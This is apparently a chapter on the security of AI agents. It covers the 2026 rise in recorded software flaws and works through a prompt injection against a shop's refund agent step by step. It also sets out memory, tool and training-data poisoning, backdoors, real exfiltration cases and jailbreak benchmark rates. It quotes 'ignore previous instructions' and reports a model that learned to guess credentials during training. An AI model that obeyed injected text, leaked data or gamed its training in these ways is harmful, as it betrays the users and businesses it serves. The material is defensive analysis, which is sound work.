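The number of software flaws publicly recorded each year more than doubled in 2026. Each entry in the public catalogue has a number called a *CVE*. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws.

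Better record-keeping explains part of the rise. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that GitHub and VulnCheck have expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that many free software projects are only now getting sustained attention. Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so the total doesn't show that software became twice as bad in a year.

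Attackers use only a small fraction of recorded flaws. VulnCheck's figure was about 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, because the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number of exploited ones. Garrity explains that the figure is the ratio of flaws that became known as exploited in a given period to flaws published in that period, and that the two groups overlap only partly. For example, a flaw from 2023 that attackers first used in 2026 counts towards the 2026 figure.

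The number of exploited flaws rises as the total grows, even if the exploited share stays the same. If the share held at 1.4% until mid-November, attackers would have begun to exploit about 1,400 flaws in 2026, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) recorded for all of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers, who use a stricter count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025.

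The evidence on speed is mixed. Garrity found that in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in earlier years. However, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future says the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24 (Carrier Management, 2026). The two companies must be measuring different things, but both report that attackers have become faster. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and updated versions of a program, which reveals what the update fixed and how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

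Criminals have also used AI to find a previously unknown software flaw. In May 2026, Google reported the first such case it had identified. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an ordinary flaw in a widely used administration tool let attackers bypass the second step of a login. The group planned to attack many targets at once, but mistakes in its code probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw.

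Defenders benefit from the same abilities when they find a flaw first. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI's help and could confirm attacks using 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. But publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, and the first attempts on LiteLLM's settings came a day after its flaw became public. If a critical flaw became public in the software behind the kitchen shop's approval page, the shop's engineers might have only a day to install the fix, however well they had protected the model.

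### What this does to the likelihood of compromise

Recorded flaws add to a product's risk only if attackers exploit them. Suppose the public catalogue gains ten flaws a year in the refund agent's software, each with a 1.4% chance of exploitation. The chance that attackers somewhere exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.986^10, or about 13%. If the number of flaws doubles and each flaw's chance of exploitation stays the same, the overall chance rises to about 25%. If each flaw's chance also halves, the overall chance stays at about 13%.

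The shop's own risk is lower, because attackers have to reach it before its engineers install the update. Engineers now have more updates to install, because more flaws are published, and less time to install each one, because attackers move faster. Systems that are updated slowly are therefore probably more likely to be compromised than before. The risk may have fallen for owners who update within a day or two, since researchers are now removing flaws that attackers could otherwise have found and used in secret.

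AI products may be worse placed than most in this race. Many depend on young, fast-changing packages such as LiteLLM, whose operators sometimes leave the default key in place. But the evidence doesn't show that AI products are more likely to be compromised than other software. Garrity's 28 exploited flaws in AI products are far fewer than those in website-building software, which made up a third of the total. Nobody has counted how many AI products were exposed to attack.

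A moderate change in the likelihood of compromise can reverse a comparison between automated and manual work. In the earlier example, the refund agent with an hourly limit had a 1% yearly chance of compromise and half the expected loss of the clerk's account. If slow updating doubled that chance, the agent's advantage would disappear. But the clerk's account also depends on ordinary software, so its risk would probably rise too.

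## Attacks through what the model reads and learns from

An attacker who can't break into the kitchen shop's server can instead email the refund agent and try to steer the model. This prompt injection is possible because the model receives the shop's instructions and the attacker's email as one piece of text.

### A prompt injection, step by step

Suppose a customer receives a $38 kettle and a $640 coffee machine, both in perfect order, then emails the shop to say the kettle arrived cracked. Below the complaint, the customer adds a fake notice from the shop's head office. According to the notice, the $100 limit no longer applies to trade customers, and this customer is one. The notice instructs the support system to refund the coffee machine in full but mention only the kettle in its reply.

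1. The connecting code combines the email with the shop's instructions, the returns policy and the order record.
2. It sends all of this to the model as one sequence of *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. The code may add labels to show where the email starts and ends, but the labels are tokens too.
3. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Every earlier token can affect the calculation, including those the attacker wrote.
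4. If the false notice has more effect than the shop's own rule, the model outputs a request to refund $640.
5. The connecting code finds a correctly written request and forwards it with the payment credential, which allows refunds up to the full price.
6. The model drafts an apology for the cracked kettle, and the code sends it.

A clerk who reads the reply the next morning will see nothing wrong. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress this danger in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, because users tend to look only at an agent's final message and not at the long record of what it did. In one of their test scenarios, a fake marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. If the attack works, the summary looks ordinary and the user misses the deadline.

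Step 4 may not happen, because the model may ignore the notice or pass the email to a clerk. But a failed attempt wastes only one email, and the attacker can reuse any wording that works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model similarly says that an attacker targeting an assistant that summarises a user's inbox doesn't need to choose a victim, because one successful email can go to a thousand inboxes.

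### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Kim and colleagues call an injection *direct* if the attacker controls part of a user's input to the agent, and *indirect* if the attacker plants the instruction in material that the agent retrieves, such as a web page. Which label applies depends on who counts as the user. In the attack above, the user is the shop, which set the refund agent to work, so the customer's email is outside material and the injection is indirect. If the shop put the same agent behind a chat window, a customer who typed the same false notice would be attempting a direct injection.

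Indirect injection can reach people who never deal with the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyses an attack on Claude Code that began with an instruction hidden in a code file. The instruction told the agent to read secret keys on the programmer's computer and then run "ping", a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. The agent put the keys into the name of the computer it was pinging, and the internet's name lookup system sent them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its makers had mistakenly let "ping" run without approval.

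*Jailbreaking* means getting a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. The person who types a jailbreak wants the forbidden answer, whereas in an indirect injection the user wants something innocent and the model follows a stranger's instructions instead. Developers measure the two separately, as OpenAI does in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

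Refunding a coffee machine is a normal thing for the shop's agent to do, so the model can't spot the attack by judging whether the action is harmful in itself. It has to work out whether the request came from someone with the right to ask for the refund. Dziemian and colleagues therefore designed their scenarios so that the harmful action always resembles the work the agent is already doing. For example, a coding agent that should fix a bug might receive an instruction to add a hidden way into the program.

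An attacker can also mislead an agent by giving it false information, without any instructions. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, and one of their examples is a false value for a sensitive financial setting. The customer who lied about a crack in an unbroken kettle did something similar. A model that never followed instructions from strangers could still accept false information from them, as a clerk could.

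### Why databases have a fix and models do not

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, as in the earlier example where the order number "1042 OR 1=1" made the shop's database return every order. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a *prepared statement*, also called a parameterised query. The connecting code first sends the database a command with a blank where the order number goes, and the database works out the command's structure. The code then sends the customer's text separately to fill the blank. Because the structure is already fixed, the text can't change it, however an attacker words it. The database looks for an order whose number is literally "1042 OR 1=1" and finds none.

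On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warns that many security specialists wrongly assume the two flaws are alike and therefore expect a similar remedy. Engineers can enforce the separation between commands and data in a database because the database treats them differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text that tells the system to approve the CV. Nothing inside the model marks that text as material to score rather than an instruction to obey.

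Developers can make the attack harder by training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, labelling outside text, or using a second program to look for suspicious passages. David C expects these measures to reduce the risk, but he describes them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He is most sceptical of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can always reword them. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a confused deputy that programmers can't completely fix.

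This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee from current models, but it does not prove that a guarantee is impossible. David C writes only that the problem may never have a complete fix. No existing language model provably keeps instructions and data apart, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open question whether anyone can build a practical one that does.

Prepared statements stop a customer from changing the command, but not from requesting someone else's record by its number, as the researchers did at McHire. Perfectly separating instructions from data would leave a similar gap in an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an attacker could still corrupt the values the model passes to its tools.

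The history of SQL injection explains the NCSC's urgency. The flaw became known in the 1990s, and according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were central to many websites and few had protection. Defaults improved after a decade of leaks. He fears that companies will build language models into most of their applications in the same way, but with no equivalent of the prepared statement to adopt later.

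### Instructions that an agent has to follow

The refund agent couldn't do its job if it followed only its developer's instructions, because its job is to act on instructions from strangers, such as "Please refund my kettle."

The same difficulty arises with information about how to do a task. Suppose the courier company changes its tracking service, and the agent's next search returns an error message: "Use the 12-digit parcel number instead of the order number." A competent agent would follow this instruction. Coding agents depend on this ability even more, because they often have to use unfamiliar software. They read its documentation, which is mostly instructions, and follow links to more of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this ability as one of the main benefits of agents. People give them incomplete tasks and expect them to find the missing steps along the way.

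Web browsers handle a comparable problem fairly well. A web page can load programs from other sites, and the browser runs them safely by tracking which address each program came from and restricting what it can access. Agents lack a good version of either safeguard. By the time a sentence reaches the model, it may be hard to tell where it came from, and nothing confines its influence to one part of the model's work. A digital signature could show that instructions really came from the courier, but they might still be unsafe, since an attacker might have taken over the courier's website.

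So the agent needs to judge which instructions to follow, and for what purpose. The courier may tell it which parcel number to use but not whom to refund. A customer may ask for a refund but not change the refund policy. The shop's owner can easily state these distinctions in particular cases, but it is much harder to state them in advance for every message the agent might receive, which is one reason developers leave them to the model's judgement.

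### Poisoned memory, tools and training data

The coffee-machine email has to work when the agent reads it. An attacker gets more chances by changing something the model reads repeatedly or learns from.

**Memory** is an easy target because the agent itself writes to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac computers, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. The attacker hid an instruction in a web page or document. When a user had ChatGPT read it, ChatGPT saved the instruction to memory. From then on, the app sent every new conversation to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text of the conversation.

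The paper identifies three failures. Outside text could change a store that the app treated as the user's preferences. The app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't call for it. And nothing stopped private information from going to a server the user had no reason to trust. Fixing any one of these could have stopped the continuing theft, but only fixing the first would have kept false memories out. The refund agent's notes have the same weakness. If an email persuaded the agent to record that a customer was "approved for refunds without limit", the note would reappear with every later email from that customer and look as if the shop had written it. An attacker who failed to get $640 today could therefore plant a note and try again in a month.

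**Tool descriptions** reach the model even more often. The makers of each tool write a short text telling the model what it does, and Kim and colleagues describe attacks in which someone puts instructions into that text or into the tool's name. Suppose the shop adds a free currency converter from an outside supplier. Its description says that, for accurate results, the agent must include the customer's full name and address in every conversion request. The supplier collects this information, and because the converter works correctly, nobody has a reason to examine it. The attacker doesn't need to send the shop anything. If the connecting code gives the model its list of tools each time an email arrives, the model reads the malicious sentence about 600 times a day. Tool descriptions also normally contain instructions for the model, so a model trained to be suspicious of emails might still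 follow the malicious one.

The supplier could also provide an honest description for an engineer to read before installing the tool, then change the description the following week. To catch this, the shop would need to compare each new description with the one the engineer approved.

**Training data** affects the model itself. During training, a developer adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its output fits a large set of examples. An attacker who can add examples may be able to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the shop trains its own small model on past emails and the clerks' decisions. Over a year, a fraudster sends dozens of small, believable claims that all end with the same odd phrase, and the clerks pay them. The model may learn to grant a refund when an email contains that phrase. Tests that left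 the phrase out would not reveal the backdoor, and the shop would probably have to retrain the model to be sure of removing it.

Kim and colleagues consider model poisoning severe but less practical than attacks from outside, because they class it as an attack that requires access to an agent's internal parts. That is reasonable for a model that a large company trains privately, but less so for models that learn from public text or customers' messages, since an attacker can supply examples to those without any special access.

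A fault in some training tasks can change how a model behaves in others. According to Anthropic, some of the practice tasks it used to train Claude Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer unintentionally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. Related ways of cheating then appeared in tasks that were not part of the training. Anthropic checked every task of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future training. Nobody had planted the faulty tasks, and an attacker might find it hard to cause such an effect on purpose. But a developer that can include flawed examples by mistake could presumably also overlook some that an attacker had disguised.

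### How often attacks succeed

Results from before 2026 are a poor guide to current models, but researchers learned from them to distrust fixed tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who adapt to the defence they face. According to Dziemian and colleagues' summary, these attackers easily bypassed defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Anthropic cites the study when it warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

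Dziemian and colleagues therefore had people attack the models in a three-week public competition, which the security company Gray Swan hosted with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

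In each of the 41 scenarios, the participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents were within a single exchange. That claim is slightly too strong, because a more skilled attacker might have beaten the participants' average. Many of the attempts were also drafts, since participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging.

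Gray Swan then turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The version Anthropic reported in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan picked because they worked on many models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
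| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic published these figures about its own product, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic also left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

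Progress has been fast. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. In February 2026, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding test. But when it operated a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. The tests differ too much to show a precise trend. They do show that an attack with a low success rate on one attempt can have a high one when repeated, and that the same model can be safe in one setting and weak in another.

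The most demanding test in Anthropic's report used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic also measured the effect of its *probes*, which inspect what an agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The results are for models that could reason before answering.

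| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 38 of 40 | 13% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 40 of 40 | 18% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 36 of 40 | 16% | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the successful attempts but fully protected only two of the 38 scenarios that attackers had broken. A defence that blocks most individual attempts can therefore offer very little protection against someone who can try 200 times.

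All of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in this test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a filter that passes requests that might involve hacking to Opus 4.8, and about 64% of the requests took this route. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and no attack on those succeeded. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance somewhat, because the filter could have sent the most aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8. The distinction hardly matters to the product's users, because an attacker needs to fool only one of the models that might answer. In this test, a measure against one kind of misuse made another kind easier.

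Anthropic considers the test much harsher than reality, because real attackers can't train on the exact task and may be detected if they keep trying. Both reasons are weaker for a product like the refund agent. It replies to its attackers, so they can learn from each failure. And if 50 shops use the same product, an attacker could open a small shop, sign up for the product and practice on it in private.

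Results are better when several defences work together. Anthropic tested browser agents in 110 settings, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on both the probes and the automated check on the agent's actions. A test on finished products would be more informative, and one is under way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for prompt injections against agents in the form companies ship.

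### Whether better models will solve the problem

Optimists can point to a steep fall in the success rate of prompt injection attacks within a year. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the trend continues, successful attacks might become so rare that companies could treat them like any other small operating loss.

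Later results for the same model show that this conclusion was premature. In September's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of 110 settings without safeguards and in none with them. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in all 40 of its coding scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% at Opus 5's release to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The new attacks probably explain most of the rise, although the testing arrangements also changed. A success rate depends on both the model and the attacks used to test it, and attackers keep changing their methods.

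Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most capable model, yet attacks succeeded far less often against Sonnet 5 in the coding tests. More capable models will help only if developers train them specifically to resist these attacks.

Even a very good rate leaves some successes when attackers try often enough:

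**expected successes = number of attempts × success rate per attempt**

An attacker could make 10,000 attempts by sending two emails a day to each of 50 shops for 100 days. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 10 of those attempts would succeed. At Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7%, about 470 would have succeeded, so the improvement is large.

The figure of 10 is an average that assumes a constant success rate. The competition gives this assumption some support, because successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. The chance of at least one success is harder to calculate, because some tasks are harder to attack than others and so attempts aren't fully independent. If they were, the chance would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Independence would also have given an attacker a 99% chance of breaking Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. But attackers can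 also copy what works. Dziemian and colleagues found general-purpose attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. Once an attacker has found one of these, the next attempt is much more likely to succeed than the average suggests.

A test with no successes can't rule out a rate of this size. If Fable 5.1's true rate in the coding test had been 0.1%, there would still have been about a 6% chance of no successes in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. Showing that a rate is far below one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of attempts, and the result would apply only to the attacks tested.

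*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. It bases this partly on the years researchers spent trying to make image-recognition models resistant to altered pictures, while others kept breaking the defences. The paper also argues that natural language is too ambiguous for a model's reading of it to decide who may do what. The historical evidence is suggestive, but today's models differ a lot from those image classifiers, and Fable 5.1's results are better than that history would suggest. The argument about ambiguity is more durable, because if a customer writes that a manager has already agreed to a refund, even a perfect reader can't tell from the email whether that is true.

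According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. A low rate of successful attacks can still be good enough, depending on how much harm one success does. If the payment company capped the refund agent at $100 a refund, ten successes would cost the shop at most $1,000, and cutting successes from 470 to ten would save it up to $46,000. If one success could copy the addresses of 300,000 customers, the same reduction would help the shop much less, because the first success would do nearly all the harm. David C advises organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do with controls outside it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model.

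## Secure-development practices that carry over, and those that need changing

Secure-development practices predate language models, and security specialists disagree about how far they apply to AI products. Some hold that AI security should be part of existing cyber security, while others argue that AI agents break assumptions on which existing practices rest.

Lai and Spring describe AI as "software that does fancy data processing" and want developers to apply established secure-development practices at every stage, from design to retirement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners agree. An AI product runs on ordinary hardware and networks and faces many of the same threats as other software, so an organisation can protect it with the identity management, monitoring and incident plans it already has.

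*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's guidance for AI developers, supports the second position by pointing out that AI blurs the boundary between a system's code and its data. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) examines agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can browse the web, edit files and install extensions. It calls such agents insecure by default because a single program combines four properties that would each be manageable on their own: it takes in untrusted text, acts by itself, accepts extensions and holds high privileges.

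The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Li and colleagues also treat the problem as one of software engineering, and the Five Eyes agencies accept that controls designed for people don't always suit agents.

Booth and colleagues' guidance gives a rough measure of how much carries over. Of its 48 tasks, 42 come from NIST's framework for software in general. Ten of those 42 need no additions for AI, and the other 32 come with AI-specific advice. The six new tasks cover training data, model weights (the numbers inside a model) and the monitoring of development systems. The count probably overstates how much carries over, because the guidance excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, and the refund agent reads strangers' emails only once it is in operation.

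A practice carries over unchanged when it works regardless of what the model outputs. For example, a login page rejects a wrong password whether or not the product uses a model. A practice needs changing when it assumes that a program always does the same thing with the same input, or that commands and data are separate.

### Secure by design

*Secure by design* means that a product's maker builds security in from the start and ships safe default settings. In Lai and Spring's account, the maker treats customers' security as a core business requirement, and the product is safe to use with little or no configuration and at no extra cost. AgentCore's default role was the opposite, because customers had to read a warning and write a narrower role themselves.

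Developers often take shortcuts they plan to correct later, which engineers call technical debt. Lai and Spring consider these shortcuts especially dangerous in AI, which they call the "high interest credit card" of technical debt.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents, by default, stop and ask a person when the situation is uncertain. They also advise owners to give an agent little access at first and add more as they learn how it behaves. A supplier could ship the refund agent so that it only drafts refunds until the shop has set a limit with the payment company. A shop that never opened the settings would then have a slower but safer product.

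### Practices that carry over as they are

Appendix A of the Five Eyes guidance lists security measures that an organisation should have in place before it adopts agents. Most of them would suit any program. The table shows the main ones and two that the appendix doesn't name: memory-safe languages, which Lai and Spring recommend, and patching, which the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) requires where possible.

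| Practice | What it prevents | At the kitchen shop |
|---|---|---|
| Strong login | Entry with a guessed or stolen password | A thief also needs the clerk's physical security key to approve a refund |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen key for months | The payment key expires once the agent has dealt with an email |
| Integrity and freshness checks on messages | Altered requests, and old requests sent again | The payment company pays a copied refund request only once |
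| Rate limiting | Floods of requests | 50,000 emails can't use up the model budget overnight |
| Checked dependencies | Malicious or neglected packages entering the product | An engineer checks who maintains a package before installing it |
| Signed releases | Changes to a file on its way to the customer | The server rejects an update that someone has altered |
| Safe defaults | Dangerous settings that nobody chose | A new tool starts with no access to orders |
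| Memory-safe languages | Input that overwrites the program's own memory | A booby-trapped photo of a kettle can't take over the program that resizes it |
| Patching | Attacks through published flaws | The approval page gets a critical fix within a day |
| Rehearsed incident response | Hours lost finding out who can cut off access | The night manager knows how to cancel the payment key |

Some of these practices protect less than their names suggest. The credentials in the AgentCorruption attack were short-lived, but the researchers still had time to copy private chats. A signature shows that a file came from its maker and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The tampered version of Amazon Q came from Amazon's build system, so a signature on it would have been valid. Appendix A also recommends SLSA, a framework for protecting software throughout its supply chain.

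Incident response works the same way for an AI product, but the fallback is harder to keep ready. Booth and colleagues advise organisations to consider being prepared to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means. At five minutes an email, answering the refund agent's 600 daily emails by hand would take 50 hours of work a day, which would require at least seven clerks on eight-hour shifts. A rehearsal would show whether the shop still employs enough people who know how to do this.

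In Appendix A, the agencies tell organisations to include only components that the owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. This doesn't carry over literally to large language models, because nobody fully understands them. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. An owner can still accept the risks knowingly, based on test results and external limits on the model rather than on reading the code.

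### Threat models and component lists

In *threat modelling*, engineers work out what attackers might want from a system, where they could get in and what would happen if they did. The entry points to an ordinary web shop include the login page and the order form, while those to an agent include every source of text it reads, even tool descriptions and its own notes.

Li and colleagues trace the danger through eight stages, from the arrival of a message to the storage of logs. The last stage is easy to miss, but it matters because an attacker's text can be loaded from long-term storage in a later session.

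If a model's output controls a tool, David C estimates the impact of prompt injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to that tool. The shop can therefore ask what a stranger could do with the refund tool and the order search, without guessing which wording might fool the model.

ETSI adds that developers should manage the risks of abilities the product doesn't need. If the refund agent's model can read images but the shop handles only text, the image reader gives attackers an extra entry point without benefiting the shop. ETSI also requires developers and operators to address the security risks of each new or changed setting. The Five Eyes agencies warn that catalogues of attacks mostly cover language models and may omit threats specific to agents, so an engineer who relies on a catalogue alone will probably miss some.

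A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a product. When someone announces a flaw in a package, the list shows whether the product contains it. Lai and Spring want these lists to include models and the data they depend on. ETSI requires developers to publish a *cryptographic hash* for each model component they supply. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. For public training data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the date. If researchers later find that an attacker poisoned a web page in May, the developer can check whether it copied the page before then.

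The shop can record the name and version of its hosted model, but it can't check the model file or see the training data. Even developers may not know where all their data came from, and Booth and colleagues ask them to document what they don't know. Agents can load new packages and tools while they run, so a list of components made on release day may soon be incomplete. Even a complete list shows only which components are present, so a model with a hidden backdoor has the same kind of entry as a clean one.

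### Testing against a tolerated failure rate

An ordinary security test gives the same pass or fail result each time it is run. If the refund agent's connecting code rejects "1042 OR 1=1" as an order number today, it will reject it tomorrow. But the agent's model may reject a false notice 999 times and act on it the next time. Testers therefore need to repeat each attack many times, and the owner has to decide in advance what failure rate is acceptable.

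If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. If the shop will tolerate a rate of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 trials in total for the same confidence.

The tolerable rate of successful attacks depends on how much harm one can do. With a hard limit on refunds, the shop could accept a few a year. If a single successful attack could expose every customer's address, the shop couldn't practically run enough trials to show that the rate was low enough, so it would have to change the design.

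These calculations assume that the test attacks resemble real ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sampling many responses to the same prompt and varying the agent's tools, its autonomy and the other agents around it. They also warn that models may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They call reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible" with current methods. That seems too strong for comparisons between models that face the same attacks, but it is a fair reason not to treat a measured rate as a guarantee.

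Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model after any retraining and whenever developers add a data source. ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use, so the shop's supplier can't rely entirely on the model maker's results. ETSI also recommends independent testers.

### Logs and change control

Logs for an AI product also have to record what the model read, what it output and which tools it called, because a payment log doesn't show why an agent issued a refund.

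David C recommends this partly because it can expose an attack early. Attackers usually have to refine their wording, and their failed attempts may leave traces. If the refund agent requests 15 other customers' orders and the connecting code blocks every request, the shop has lost nothing yet but has good reason to investigate.

More detailed logs create a new risk because they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so an attacker who can read them may not need access to the database. The shop should restrict access to the logs and delete them after a set period, even though deletion limits how far back an investigator can look. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend running agents where they have no write access to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't erase the record of its actions.

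*Change control* means that nobody alters a live product without review, testing and a way to undo the change. Companies apply it to code, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and its model. If a support manager adds the sentence "Be generous with trade customers" to the refund agent's instructions, the false notice about trade customers may work more often even though the code is unchanged, so the shop should treat the added sentence as a new release.

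ETSI recommends logging every change to a system's standing instructions and running new security tests after a major update, as for a new model. Operators must tell users before updating a model. A company that relies on a hosted model needs its supplier's help with this, and ETSI suggests that suppliers offer previews and fixed versions that customers can select. A fixed version name may not be enough if the model passes some requests to an older model, as Fable 5.1 did.

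Booth and colleagues want developers to set criteria for rolling back to an earlier version. Rolling back is riskier with models than with ordinary code, because an earlier model may lack the fault that prompted the rollback but be easier to trick. Developers therefore need to know how the earlier model performs against current attacks.

### What counts as a flaw and who fixes it

When a researcher finds a flaw in a package, the maintainer fixes it, and users can look up its CVE number to see which versions to replace. Lai and Spring want AI developers to adopt CVE numbers too, and ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws, but hosted AI products don't fit this system well.

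The EchoLeak attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak information without the user clicking anything. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and published an advisory, but told customers they didn't need to do anything because it had installed the patch on its own servers. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the affected version as "-". The CVE number was still useful because customers could learn from it that their data had been at risk and that they might want to look for signs of theft.

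It is often unclear who should fix a flaw. If the coffee-machine email works, the model's maker could train the model to resist it, the product's maker could enforce a refund limit in code, or the shop could ask the payment company to set one. Each might expect the others to act, as AWS expected its customers to with AgentCorruption. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell their users.

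The hardest question is what to report as a vulnerability. Some wording will occasionally fool almost any model, and a CVE number for each wording would be useless because attackers can always write another. It is more sensible to record the specific route that turns a fooled model into harm, such as Claude Code's permission to run "ping" without approval, because developers can fix that route and check the fix. They can report the model's general susceptibility separately, as a measured rate with the test that produced it.

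### From report to repair

Developers normally repair an input flaw by filtering out the dangerous input or correcting the code that mishandles it. Neither fully fixes prompt injection. The Five Eyes agencies recommend filters but say input controls only "partially mitigate" the risks.

The fix for McHire's missing permission check was conventional. Paradox made it by the day after the report, and a tester could confirm that it worked by asking for another applicant's record and checking that the server refused the request.

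ShadowLeak, a prompt injection against ChatGPT's research agent, took longer to repair. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), an attacker sent the victim an email with instructions in tiny or white text. When the agent read the inbox, it followed the instructions and leaked the inbox's contents. The security company Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August.

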